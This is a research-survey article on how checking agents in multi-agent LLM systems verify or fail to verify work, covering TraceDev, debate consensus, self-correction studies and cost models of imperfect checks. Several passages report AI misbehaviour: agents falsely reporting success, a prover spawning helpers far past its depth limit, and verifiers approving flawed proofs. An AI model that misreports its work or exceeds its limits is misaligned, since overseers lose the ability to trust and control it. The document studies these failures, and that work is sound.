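Software engineers use the term traceability for a record that links each requirement to the design, code and tests that serve it. They can follow the links forward to find requirements that nobody has implemented, or backward to find code that nobody asked for. Maintaining the links by hand is laborious, and a lot of earlier research therefore tried to recover them after the software was finished. *TraceDev* builds them while its agents work.

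The system starts from a use case, a structured description of how someone uses a program. It lists who takes part, what must be true beforehand, the steps, what must be true afterwards, and any quality requirements. In one example, a tourism agency edits the entry for a heritage site and must already be logged in to do so. When *TraceDev* gave this use case to ChatDev, the resulting code followed the main steps but left out the login condition.

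TraceDev divides the work among five agents:

1. The refiner rewrites the use case in a standard format and adds missing subjects, so "Check that..." becomes "The system checks that...". A program checks the format and sends the text back if it is wrong.
2. The designer draws one diagram of the program's classes and another of the messages between them.
3. The developer writes code from the diagrams.
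4. The tester writes unit tests from the refined use case and the code, runs them, and returns any errors to the developer for up to five repairs.
5. The validator links requirements, design and code in a graph and looks for missing links.

During the design phase, the validator uses a language model to look for a part of the design that corresponds to each condition or step in the use case. During the coding phase, it uses a program that analyses the code's structure to look for a definition or call that matches each design element. When a link is missing, the validator reports the gap to the designer or the developer, for up to three rounds. In the checkout, a language condition with no counterpart in the design would go back to the designer.

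A link from a requirement to code doesn't show that the code works. The requirement for the checkout's total could be linked all the way to a method called `show_total`, and the total could still be minus 450. The graph also contains no tests, so it records who or what is responsible but not the evidence, and the strongest remedy needs both.

*TraceDev* limits the rounds of repair because wrong links may trigger unnecessary changes. A wrong link can also hide an omission. For example, if the model links "receipt in the customer's language" to a general email class, the validator reports no gap, even if the code ignores the customer's language.

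### What TraceDev's validator and tester each contribute

*TraceDev* compared its system with ChatDev and MetaGPT on 58 use cases from the tourism system eTour and 67 from SMOS, a system used in education. A language model wrote tests from each use case and its reference code, and the researchers kept the 2,141 tests that the reference code passed. These tests may require behaviour that is in the reference code but not in the use case. OpenAI found this fault in SWE-bench Verified.

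The two measures are semantic coverage and success rate. For semantic coverage, a model judge reads the code and decides whether it implements what a test describes. If it does, the researchers run the test. The success rate is the share of tests that pass.

| Use cases | Model | TraceDev success | ChatDev success | MetaGPT success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 53.63% | 23.40% | 18.71% |
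| SMOS | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 56.82% | 24.74% | 12.89% |
| eTour | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.19% | 16.52% | 20.01% |
| SMOS | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.78% | 16.80% | 16.01% |

TraceDev passed at least twice as many tests as either baseline in every row, though it still failed around half of them. The comparison also favored TraceDev, since its format check and requirement extraction are both designed for use cases. Requests in other forms need new rules.

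The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on eTour with one agent removed at a time to see what each agent contributed. The table shows where each removal hurt performance the most.

| Agent removed | Measure | Full system | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | Semantic coverage | 54.78% | 39.91% |
| Tester | Success rate | 47.19% | 13.9% |
| Designer | Lines of code per use case | 416 | 197 |

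They also removed the refiner and concluded that the system performs best with all its agents, but removing the refiner caused none of the largest drops.

The validator mostly affects whether the code contains the required functions, and the tester whether those functions work. Coverage was lowest without the validator, at 39.91%, so the judge must have found code for at least that share of the tested behaviour in the version without a tester. But that version passed only 13.9% of the tests, so most of the code the judge found failed when it ran. The version without a tester still produced 409 lines of code per use case, nearly as many as the full system.

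Running the code therefore made the larger difference to the final result, but the comparison somewhat favors the tester. Removing it also removed up to five rounds of repair, and some of the drop may have come from code that didn't compile. The lowest success rate of any version was 13.9%, and the rate without the validator was higher than that. Neither result shows how much an extra round of work would have achieved without links or tests to guide it.

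The validator can also miss anything the refiner left out, because it builds its graph from the refined use case and the automatic check on the refiner's work covers only the format. If the refiner dropped the login condition but kept the format correct, the validator would have no entry to trace for it, and every remaining requirement could still have a complete set of links.

### Giving every orchestrator the original task

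The TraceDev agents that run after the refiner work from the rewritten use case or from later documents. In HTN-Orchestrate, the tree-shaped research system by Deng and colleagues, each local orchestrator receives the original task along with its own objective, the descriptions of the tasks above it, and summaries of the results it depends on.

The workers get less information. A model writes each assignment from the local objective, the worker's role and the evidence so far, and a researcher also receives the original constraints. At the top of the tree, the model that writes the final answer must check that the answer covers every field the user requested. This compares the result with the original request, but the model is checking its own answer.

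For the checkout, the orchestrator in charge of the receipt would see the words "in their own language" even if its objective left them out. It could then pass that condition on to the workers, so they wouldn't all have to read the whole request.

Deng and colleagues tested three changes to their system on 200 web-research questions. The full system answered 92.0% correctly. Planning all the subtasks before any research began reduced this to 90.5%, while using a single agent for each subtask or never rebuilding the plan reduced it to 89.5%. These drops amount to three and five questions. Every version gave the orchestrators the original task, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so helps. A one-question request takes up little context, but a long specification would take up more in every orchestrator.

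### When the user's words are not enough

Some requirements are too obvious for a user to mention. The shop owner didn't say that a total must never be negative, so a list that only quotes the request would omit that condition. Zhang and colleagues instructed the critic in their study to ask where a solution that looks right could still be wrong, and to treat a missing expected step as a likely fault.

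In one run, an agent translated a COBOL program into Python, and the result passed the agent's own comparisons. The critic then tried a transaction that took a balance below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version leaves out, making the record one character too long. The agent fixed the fault, and the work passed the grader.

A critic with this much freedom can also invent requirements and reject good work. One precaution is to label each condition as quoted from the user's request or inferred from it. An unmet quoted condition can then block completion, and the orchestrator can ask the user about any inferred condition that seems doubtful.

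Users also change their minds. If the owner decides halfway through that customers may combine two codes, condition 2 no longer applies, and a system that keeps only the first message will enforce a withdrawn rule. Wang and colleagues treat a constraint as valid until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. The orchestrator should keep all the user's messages in order and record which message replaced any condition that changed. The links then show what else has to change, such as the discount worker's assignment and the test that checks that the program refuses a second code.

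The list can be wrong, as the orchestrator's lists were in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. When Zhang and colleagues allowed more than one round of review, they told the critic to write a new list from the original task each time and to start by testing anything the old list had missed. A second round raised accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 62.7% to 65.6%. But two critics in a single round raised it to 64.4% with no revised list, so much of the gain may come from the extra checking.

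The user can also read the list before work begins. Reading five conditions takes less than a minute, and an owner with French-speaking customers might well notice that the list leaves out the language.

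## Why do checking agents approve work that misses the goal?

A checking agent can have the user's full request and a complete list of conditions and still approve a checkout that fails one of them. It may look at the wrong evidence, repeat the worker's misreading, or give in to agents that disagree with it. A correct objection has no effect if the other agents ignore it or the surrounding program mishandles it.

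### Wrong verdicts in failed and successful runs

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied the MAST labels to newer models, using agents that investigate faults in computer systems. Each agent worked alone, searched logs, alerts and performance data for the original cause, and checked its own diagnosis. With all three models, incorrect verification was much more common in failed runs than in successful ones.

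| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

The paper calls these errors strongly predictive of failure, but better checking would not necessarily have prevented the failures. Part of the correlation comes from how the errors are defined. A run in which the agent checks a wrong diagnosis and submits it is almost automatically counted as having one, while a successful run is counted only if the agent made a mistake along the way.

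Missing evidence can also lead to both a wrong diagnosis and its approval. In many runs, the agent never fetched the data that pointed to the true cause. Suppose a sale brings so many visitors to a shop's website that its database runs out of memory. An agent that never looks at the traffic may blame the database and find support in the error log. A stricter check might reject that diagnosis, but someone would still have to find the traffic data.

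The paper's remedy mainly changes how the system searches for root causes. A fixed program decides which component to examine next, and the model classifies one component at a time as a cause, a symptom or healthy. This raised the share of root causes that GPT-5.1 identified in at least two of three attempts from 11.4% to 82.9%. The share reached 88.6% when the system could also revise a classification after new evidence about a neighbouring component. This revision step is the part of the design closest to a check, and for GPT-5.1 it added much less than the systematic search.

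To find out whether an error matters, researchers have to correct it and let the run continue. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) did this in *MASIF* with seven combinations of system and benchmark. They took a finished run, replaced a step containing a local error with a correction by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and resumed from there. For comparison, they also resumed from the same point without a correction.

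In four of the seven combinations, the correction rescued 23 to 46 percentage points more failed runs than simply resuming did. The other three, which included web research and general assistant tasks, showed no clear gain. These results are better evidence that catching errors can help, but they measure detection and repair together. Some of the agents ran on a 27-billion-parameter model, so part of the gain may come from a stronger model doing one step.

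### Checking a report instead of the work

A checker that reads only a report or log can test whether the account is consistent, but not whether the user received a working result. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded runs of 12 multi-agent systems in *MAESTRO*. About three quarters of the failures produced no error message, only an answer that looked plausible but was wrong or too incomplete to use.

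They also describe runs that get stuck in a review loop, where the correct answer keeps appearing but the system never delivers it. A judge watching the run live can see that it never finished, but one reading the record afterwards may find the correct answer and count the run as a success.

Ma and colleagues then gave three judge models the systems' final answers, the correct answers and the same list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had broadly succeeded but disagreed about why runs had failed. When one system replied that its tools couldn't determine a politician's country, one judge classified this as an empty answer and another as a wrong fact. An orchestrator that relied on the second judge might tell a worker to correct a fact when the worker needed a different tool.

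Giving agents access to the evidence can reduce these failures. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this in debates, where several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, the largest effect of any design change they tested. But retrieval helps agents find the answer as well as check it, so the result doesn't show how much a checker alone would gain. Access also isn't always enough, since the agents in the file-transfer experiment read the state of the service and still reported success.

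### Checking against the wrong task

A checker that compares work with the subtask can approve work that follows a bad assignment, as with the English receipt. Giving the checker the original request removes one cause of this mistake, but it may still adopt another agent's interpretation of that request.

Suppose the planner takes "one discount code" to mean one per customer for life, when the owner meant one per order. A reviewer who reads the planner's notes before the request could test the lifetime limit thoroughly and approve a checkout that rejects returning customers' codes.

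Pitre and colleagues describe a related fault, persistent wrong framing, in which the group keeps a mistaken view of the problem even after a correction. They found it in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. All the agents were answering the same question, so the cause wasn't a requirement that an orchestrator had left out. The researchers recommend having agents reconsider the question independently, but they didn't test this. A checker could apply the recommendation by listing the request's requirements before it sees the plan or the workers' reports.

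### Sharing the worker's mistakes

If the same model writes and checks a piece of work, a misunderstanding can affect both steps. In Hamdi and colleagues' study of engineering programs, more than a quarter of the wrong programs came with tests that contained the same error.

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a model can correct itself without outside feedback. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. They compared this with an earlier method that used the answer key to stop as soon as an answer was right.

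| Model and test | First answer correct | After two rounds of self-review | With the answer key deciding when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the answer key, the models had to judge for themselves whether an answer needed changing. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The key prevented changes to correct answers. On multiple-choice questions, the key also gave the model another guess whenever the first was wrong, which would raise the score even if the review were useless.

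Having several copies of a model debate didn't solve the problem. On the mathematics test, three copies of GPT-3.5 that produced nine responses in a debate scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Huang and colleagues also found that some reported benefits of self-review came from incomplete initial instructions. On a constrained writing task, the review prompt stated requirements that the first prompt had not made clear. With those requirements in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% without review, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1%. For the checkout, this suggests putting "in the customer's language" in the assignment instead of leaving a reviewer to find the omission.

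Later papers disagreed about how general the problem was. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) cites evidence that models of the time couldn't reliably find mistakes even in simple cases, which may explain why they corrected themselves poorly. Another paper takes the opposite position in its title, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024).

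Newer models can sometimes improve their own work without outside feedback, but they still risk damaging work that was correct. In the code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 clearly improved its own drafts, while Claude Opus 4.7 broke as many of its own drafts as it repaired.

### A different model or a fresh context

Checking with a different model can help, but a model that makes different mistakes can still make too many to be a good checker. In the same code-review experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 improved GPT-5.5's drafts more than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 made Claude Opus 4.7's results worse.

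Pitre and colleagues report that teams built from one model had more trouble recovering from errors than mixed teams did, and suggest shared blind spots as a reason. But they explain in their appendix that the two kinds of team answered different questions and should not be compared, so the result is not evidence for mixing models.

A checker with a fresh context doesn't see the worker's conversation, so the worker's reasoning can't influence it. The results are mixed here too. When Zhang and colleagues showed their separate critic the log of the agent's work, the critic helped more on Terminal-Bench but less on SWE-bench Verified. A log may contain useful evidence as well as misleading explanations. One compromise, which that study didn't test, is to have the critic record a first verdict before it reads the log.

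### Relying on surface signs

A checker can quickly confirm that code compiles or that a report has every expected heading, but testing the result takes more work. ChatDev's reviewers relied on such quick checks when they approved a chess program that didn't enforce the rules. The silent failures in *MAESTRO* are similarly hard to catch because nothing in their form shows that the content is wrong.

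An agent's stated confidence also isn't a reliable sign that its answer is right. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents became more confident even when their answers were wrong. The researchers recommend a check suited to each kind of task, such as redoing the calculation in a financial answer or running a program on unusual inputs.

### Giving in to agreement

A checker may abandon a correct answer when others disagree. Models can yield to a single objection, and *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that challenging models' answers lowered their performance. In a team, several agents can object at once.

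In most of the debates by Pitre and colleagues, the agents first answered alone. They then saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise their own answers, for up to five rounds in total. The agents used open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The table compares errors in failed debates with those in a sample of 500 successful ones.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
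|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Failure to recover from an error | 37% | 94% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors as often as failed ones, but they were much less likely to settle on an answer too early (20% versus 71%). A language model identified the errors, and its instructions implied that something had gone wrong in the failed debates but didn't reveal the outcome of the successful ones. This may exaggerate the differences, but it is unlikely to account for a gap this large.

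The agents' answers show similar pressure without relying on those labels. The first majority was wrong and stayed wrong in 40.6% of debates, while the group recovered from a wrong majority in 20.7%. Agents in a correct minority changed the outcome in 5.8% of debates and failed to in 13.5%. On medical questions, however, groups recovered from most wrong majorities.

Increasing a team from three to seven agents didn't significantly reduce failures, and giving the agents explicit roles had no detectable effect. Adding a supervisor made groups switch between answers less often but didn't lower the failure rate. Three reviewers who read one another's opinions before deciding may therefore provide much less protection than three who decide independently.

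Pitre and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict premature consensus one round ahead, using the agents' answers and stated confidence but not their messages. It judged 66% of debates correctly, meaning it either warned in time or correctly gave no warning, compared with 53% for a language model that read the discussion. Its warnings were correct 60% of the time, compared with 46% for the language model. The researchers didn't test whether acting on a warning led to better answers.

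### Corrections that nobody acts on

Agents can also ignore a fault that a checker finds and reports. Pitre and colleagues found that after a premature consensus, agents were 1.62 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents in comparable debates. This is a correlation, and difficult questions could contribute to both the premature consensus and the ignored correction.

In *MASIF*, ordinary agents rarely repaired one another's mistakes, fixing only 42 of 3,044 local errors (1.4%). An orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and the agent that made the error corrected it or found a way around it in 34.6% of cases. The agents carried 17.6% forward unresolved. The remaining 36.6% mostly had little effect or ended through a retry, a timeout or the end of the run. Many of the agents had no reviewing duty, and some errors were fixed before another agent could act, so the 1.4% figure doesn't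 mean that reviewers missed nearly everything.

Objections can also be wrong, so requiring the worker to obey every one is risky. Ma and colleagues found repeated cases in which a worker returned the correct answer but the agent that revises the plan kept rejecting it until time ran out. It would be safer to settle each objection with evidence and record the result. For example, if a reviewer says that the receipt is in English, the orchestrator can place a test order for a French customer and read the email instead of asking which agent is more confident.

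### A verifier that could not approve anything

Sometimes the surrounding program mishandles the checkers' verdicts. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to look for a proof that would solve an open mathematical problem. In this problem, two people exchange messages while an adversary erases part of what they send. One can still recover the other's message if the adversary erases up to three fifths of the communication, but no method can withstand the loss of two thirds. The exact limit is unknown.

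In their system, a prover agent writes an attempt, and a coordinator decides only whether the attempt claims to be complete. Attempts that do go to three verifiers, which run on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three must approve. The researchers ran the system three times, once with each of these models as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. Twelve attempts reached the verifiers, and none passed.

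Two cautious rules made approval impossible in most cases. The unanimity rule required every verifier to approve a proof, and a fail-closed error path recorded "not approved" whenever a verifier crashed or returned something the program couldn't read. Each rule makes sense by itself, since a technical fault shouldn't let an unchecked proof through, but together they meant that a single fault was enough to block any proof.

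The Claude verifier returned no readable verdict for ten of the twelve attempts. The program found no usable output in eight cases, and the connection to the model returned an error in the other two. Even a correct proof would have failed in those ten rounds. The program stored the same value for technical faults and mathematical objections, so the runs appeared to end in ordinary rejections.

In a system that instead treats a missing verdict as approval, the same kind of fault would lead to false acceptances. An orchestrator needs a third value, besides "approved" and "rejected", for when a verifier gives no verdict. It can then repeat the failed call or report that the check is incomplete, rather than sending good work back for repair.

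Another safeguard failed without any sign in the output. The prover could create helpers, which could create more helpers, and the program was supposed to stop this after five levels. The limit held with GPT-5.4 as the prover, but Claude Opus 4.7 reached level 8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached level 108.

### What the second opinion blocked

The working verifiers disagreed in three of the twelve rounds. Each time, Gemini approved a claimed proof that two thirds is the exact limit, and GPT rejected it. In one approval, Gemini called the argument "mathematically rigorous, complete". A system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution to the open problem three times.

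Only two of the twelve attempts came from another model, so at least one of the approved attempts came from the run with Gemini as the prover. This fits the idea that a model may overlook its own mistakes, but the Gemini verifier also found fatal flaws in at least one of the Gemini prover's attempts. Xu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the benefit came from using a different model, getting a second opinion of any kind, or not letting a model grade its own work. No outside expert examined the three disputed attempts.

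### How rejected arguments entered the system's memory

The system kept a shared library of lemmas, smaller results that a prover can reuse in later attempts. A separate agent extracted them from proof attempts and the verifiers' reviews. It was supposed to keep only results that were both stated and proved in the attempt or review they came from.

This rule removes important context from a review. A verifier may assume something false and derive a result from it to show that a proof fails. The extractor can keep the result and drop the explanation that it belongs to a refutation. In one review, the verifier pointed out that a proof's equation gave 4/9, not the 5/8 the proof claimed. The calculation was correct, but the library stored it as a standalone result that a later prover could mistake for a fact about the problem.

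Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from reviews, and all of those reviews were of rejected attempts. Twenty-one of the 24 later appeared in answers to provers' questions, and 174 of the 1,469 answers cited at least one. Most of these 174 answers went to the GPT prover. None of its own attempts had reached the verifiers, so it received this material from the other runs through the shared library.

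These figures show where the lemmas came from and how often provers received them, but not whether the lemmas were false or did harm. The other 69 lemmas came from proof attempts that no ensemble had approved either. Xu and colleagues suggest leaving reviews out of the library or labelling each lemma with the argument it was meant to refute.

The same could happen in the checkout if a reviewer writes, "If the discount is 500 euros, the total becomes minus 450," and a summary keeps only "the discount is 500 euros." The next worker would then receive the description of a fault as an instruction.

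### Training a verifier with its team

The checkers so far were mostly general models instructed to review. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained the verifier together with the agent whose work it checks, using small Qwen models for mathematics. A solver proposes a solution, and a verifier accepts it or asks for another attempt. The final answer determines a reward for the whole team.

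A common training method called GRPO samples several attempts at the same problem and compares each reward with the average for the group. In a team, this can be misleading because the agents don't all act equally often. A solver that has to try again mostly on hard problems, for example, will take more of its turns in runs with low rewards. Dr. MAS therefore compares each agent's rewards only with those from its own turns:

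A = (R − μₖ) / σₖ

Here R is the reward for a run, and μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards across agent k's turns. The result, A, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the agent's actions. Using each agent's own average and standard deviation keeps the updates for different agents on a similar scale and makes training more stable.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. The single agent also received GRPO training.

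| Model size | Single agent | Team with ordinary GRPO | Dr. MAS, one shared model | Dr. MAS, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.8–57.5% | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 56.6% | 57.8–58.1% | 62.3% | 60.7% |

Training separate copies worked better for the smaller model, while sharing one copy worked better for the larger. This is some evidence that a verifier can still be useful when it shares a model with the solver, although even the separate copies began as the same model. The scores measure final answers, so they don't show whether the verifier learned to accept fewer wrong solutions or the solver learned to make fewer mistakes.

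This kind of training can go wrong. In a second experiment, a verifier decided whether a team had enough evidence to answer a question or should search for more. With ordinary GRPO and separate 7-billion-parameter models, the team learned never to call the search agent, and its average accuracy was 28.0%. Dr. MAS raised this to 43.8%, compared with 42.1% for a trained single agent. Both experiments calculated the reward using questions with known answers. A shop owner's request has no answer key, so a verifier trained this way would have to apply what it learned from those questions to a very different kind of work.

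## How much can an imperfect check improve the outcome, and what does it cost?

Every checker covered so far makes mistakes, so an orchestrator needs some way to judge whether an imperfect check is worth having. A small model helps. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't measure any real system. It uses three probabilities:

- p is the chance that a result meets the original goal.
- t is the chance that the check passes a good result.
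- f is the chance that the check passes a bad result, which is a false acceptance.

### How much of the accepted work is good

Suppose workers produce 100 results and p is 0.4, so 40 are good and 60 are bad. If t is 0.9, the check passes 36 of the good results. If f is 0.5, it also passes 30 bad ones, so 36 of the 66 accepted results (55%) are good. A stricter check with an f of 0.1 passes only 6 bad results, and 36 of 42 (86%) are good. In general:

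share of accepted results that are good = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Lowering f matters much more here than raising t. With f at 0.5, a check that never rejected good work would raise the share only from 55% to 57%. If t equals f, the check gives no information, and the share stays at 40%.

Some real judges resemble the weaker check. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones.

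Without repair, a check cannot increase the number of good results. Across the 100 jobs, it lowers that number from 40 to 36 because it rejects some good work. It also lowers the number of bad results that reach users from 60 to 30 or 6, depending on how many it catches. Iyengar found a similar loss of good results on SWE-bench Verified, where filtering a single patch per problem through a model judge cut the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%. The judge rejected some correct patches, and no second attempt was made to replace them.

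### Retrying until the check accepts

Suppose the orchestrator discards each rejected result and has a worker start again, with the same chances every time. The check accepts each attempt with probability pt + (1 − p)f, which is 0.66 for the weaker check and 0.42 for the stricter one. The expected number of attempts is the reciprocal of this probability, or about 1.5 and 2.4 respectively.

Retries replace the missing results, but they don't make an accepted result more likely to be good. That chance is still 55% or 86%, whichever attempt the check accepts. The table shows the model's predictions for 100 jobs.

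| Attempts allowed | Weaker check (f = 0.5): good / bad / no result | Stricter check (f = 0.1): good / bad / no result |
|---|---|---|
| One, without a check | 40 / 60 / 0 | 40 / 60 / 0 |
| One | 36 / 30 / 34 | 36 / 6 / 58 |
| Three | 52 / 44 / 4 | 69 / 11 / 20 |
| No limit | 55 / 45 / 0 | 86 / 14 / 0 |

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more computing power cannot lift retries above this limit. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) call the difference between the limit and p the verifier gain. In the example, this gain is about 15 percentage points for the weaker check and 46 for the stricter one.

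Lu and colleagues compared this prediction with real retries for 144 pairings of a solver and a checker. The prediction fitted better with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a limit. In their wider study, gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family. This may be because newer models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 did so visibly in 96% of its outputs, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

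### When attempts repeat the same mistake

Real attempts are rarely independent. If the assignment leaves out the receipt's language, every new worker will probably write it in English, so p is close to zero however often the orchestrator retries. If the stricter check's verdicts were independent, it would still have a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten such receipts.

Retries can therefore lower the share of accepted work that is good. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time on half the jobs and never on the other half, so p still averages 0.4. With one attempt per job and the stricter check, 86% of accepted results are good, as before. If the orchestrator retries every job until the check accepts something, all the impossible jobs end in false acceptances, and the share of accepted results that are good falls to 49%.

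Difficulty does vary this much in practice. On 128 problems from the MATH collection, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is correct on an average of 27% of tries. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

Stroebl and colleagues found that false acceptances became more common as they allowed more attempts on short programming problems. They gave each correct program one point and subtracted a penalty for each false acceptance. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even if attempts were free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero attempts. In the example, with a four-point penalty and one attempt per job, the weaker check scores 36 − 4 × 30, or −84, while the stricter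 check scores +12.

Checkers repeat their mistakes too, and more judges help only if their errors differ enough. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and barely changed the final success rate. On a set of difficult science questions, where the majority accepted fewer wrong answers, the same change raised the success rate by 1.2 to 4.8 points.

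f can also change when the worker changes. GPT-4o's wrong programs passed HumanEval's standard tests 31% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the much weaker Vicuna-7B. Upgrading the workers therefore calls for measuring the check again.

### When feedback changes the next attempt

Useful feedback can lift the outcome above the limit by raising p. Suppose a reviewer's comments raise p from 0.4 to 0.7 on every attempt after the first. If the orchestrator continues until acceptance, the share of good results rises from 86% to 91% with the stricter check and from 55% to 63% with the weaker one. If the comments mislead the worker and p drops to 0.2 on those attempts, the share with the stricter check falls to 76%.

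False rejections matter more when the workers are good. If p is 0.9, the stricter check rejects 9 good results and 9 bad ones out of 100, so half the repairs are to work that was already good. A careless repair can break good work, as happened when GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude Opus 4.7's programs.

Measured gains from retries can be small. *ExecuGraph* reports that, in a test of 30 tasks, allowing up to two retries raised the pass rate from 73.3% to 76.7%, a gain of one task. The retries added only about 10% to the tokens and 9% to the time.

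### What checks cost in tokens and time

Checks that involve more agents use more tokens. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) reports that designs with planning and verification steps used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as simpler agents. Some runs used far more, because repeated rejections and revisions made each later call longer. With one small model, 5% of the runs used about 355,000 tokens or more.

*When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) reports that, in code review, two single-agent tools used about 1,600 and 3,700 tokens per item, while two multi-agent tools used about 47,000 and 35,000.

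Letting the checker gather its own evidence also takes more tokens. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a reviewer that could search files and run code used 58 to 84 times as many prompt tokens as a simpler series of checks. When the reviewer reached a verdict, it was wrong less often than the series, at 36% versus 46% on a set of 40 runs and 11% versus 33% on a set of 20. But both sets were small, and the reviewer reached a verdict on only about half the runs.

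A slow check also delays every worker that depends on its verdict. The tool-using verifier in *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) made runs take about ten times as long. Other checks add less overhead, such as the gate in the Onedata file-transfer experiment, which raised the model bill by at most 17%.

An orchestrator can save part of its budget by stopping at the first accepted result. On programming-contest problems, Iyengar found that this used 5% to 25% less than running through the whole budget, with about the same success rate.

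### Does a verifier help when both systems have the same budget?

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a condition for when a verifier is worthwhile, based on a theoretical model of handoffs. If the check and one retry come out of a fixed token budget, they are worthwhile only if they reduce failures at least as much as giving the worker those tokens would.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested this on mathematics problems. One system generated many solutions and chose the most common answer. The other generated fewer solutions and had a trained verifier score each one several times. They counted the cost of S solutions with V verifications each as:

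C = S(1 + λV)

λ is the length of a verification relative to a solution. With λ = 2, generating one solution and verifying it 32 times takes as much compute as generating 65 unchecked solutions. The verifier needed eight times as much compute to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat majority voting's best result by 3.8%. It helped most on the hardest problems.

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) includes a newer comparison among its baselines. With 25 answers per question and about 16,000 tokens, a plain majority vote averaged 55.5% across five sets of questions. Weighting the votes by a verifier's scores lowered the average to 55.0%. The weighting improved results on olympiad mathematics but worsened them on two of the other sets.

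Voting works because these questions have short answers that a program can compare. Five workers may write five different checkouts with no common answer to count, so an orchestrator often can't use this low-compute alternative.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent systems on questions that require several facts, with the same limit on reasoning tokens for each system. At every limit except the smallest, a single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best.

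| Design, with 500 reasoning tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single agent | 39.0% |
| Two agents that criticise each other's answers | 38.0% |
| Four roles, including a sceptic | 36.5% |
| Several answers, with a judge choosing one | About 31% |

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. A message that an agent writes from its context can't contain more information about the right answer than the context does, and it may contain less. They expect multi-agent designs to become competitive when a single agent can't make good use of a long or cluttered context. The argument also doesn't apply to a check that runs the product, because the result is new information.

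Results were similar in customer service. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) compared a single agent with a team of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser. They limited the team's output tokens based on how many the single agent had used. The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average, and the team didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database. In a further test without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

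This is weak evidence against checks in general. The adviser could comment on an action but not block it, and the researchers did not test the version that could. The orchestrator also planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its write orders exactly.

Other evidence favours checks that examine the work. For example, a critic helped coding agents more than a bare rejection did. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared two ways of verifying artificial websites on nearly the same token budget. When a single model verified the sites, 70.4% of tasks on them were feasible, compared with 87.4% when verifiers directed later checks to likely defects. The comparison did not include sites built without a verifier, so it shows only that the design of a check can matter as much as its budget.

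### Where errors enter long runs

Where the checks go matters when the budget is limited. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and found that agents mostly ignored contrary evidence. They also traced where each error began. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run. About 42% of the errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were invented facts or results.

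In ten runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents never worked on the real question.

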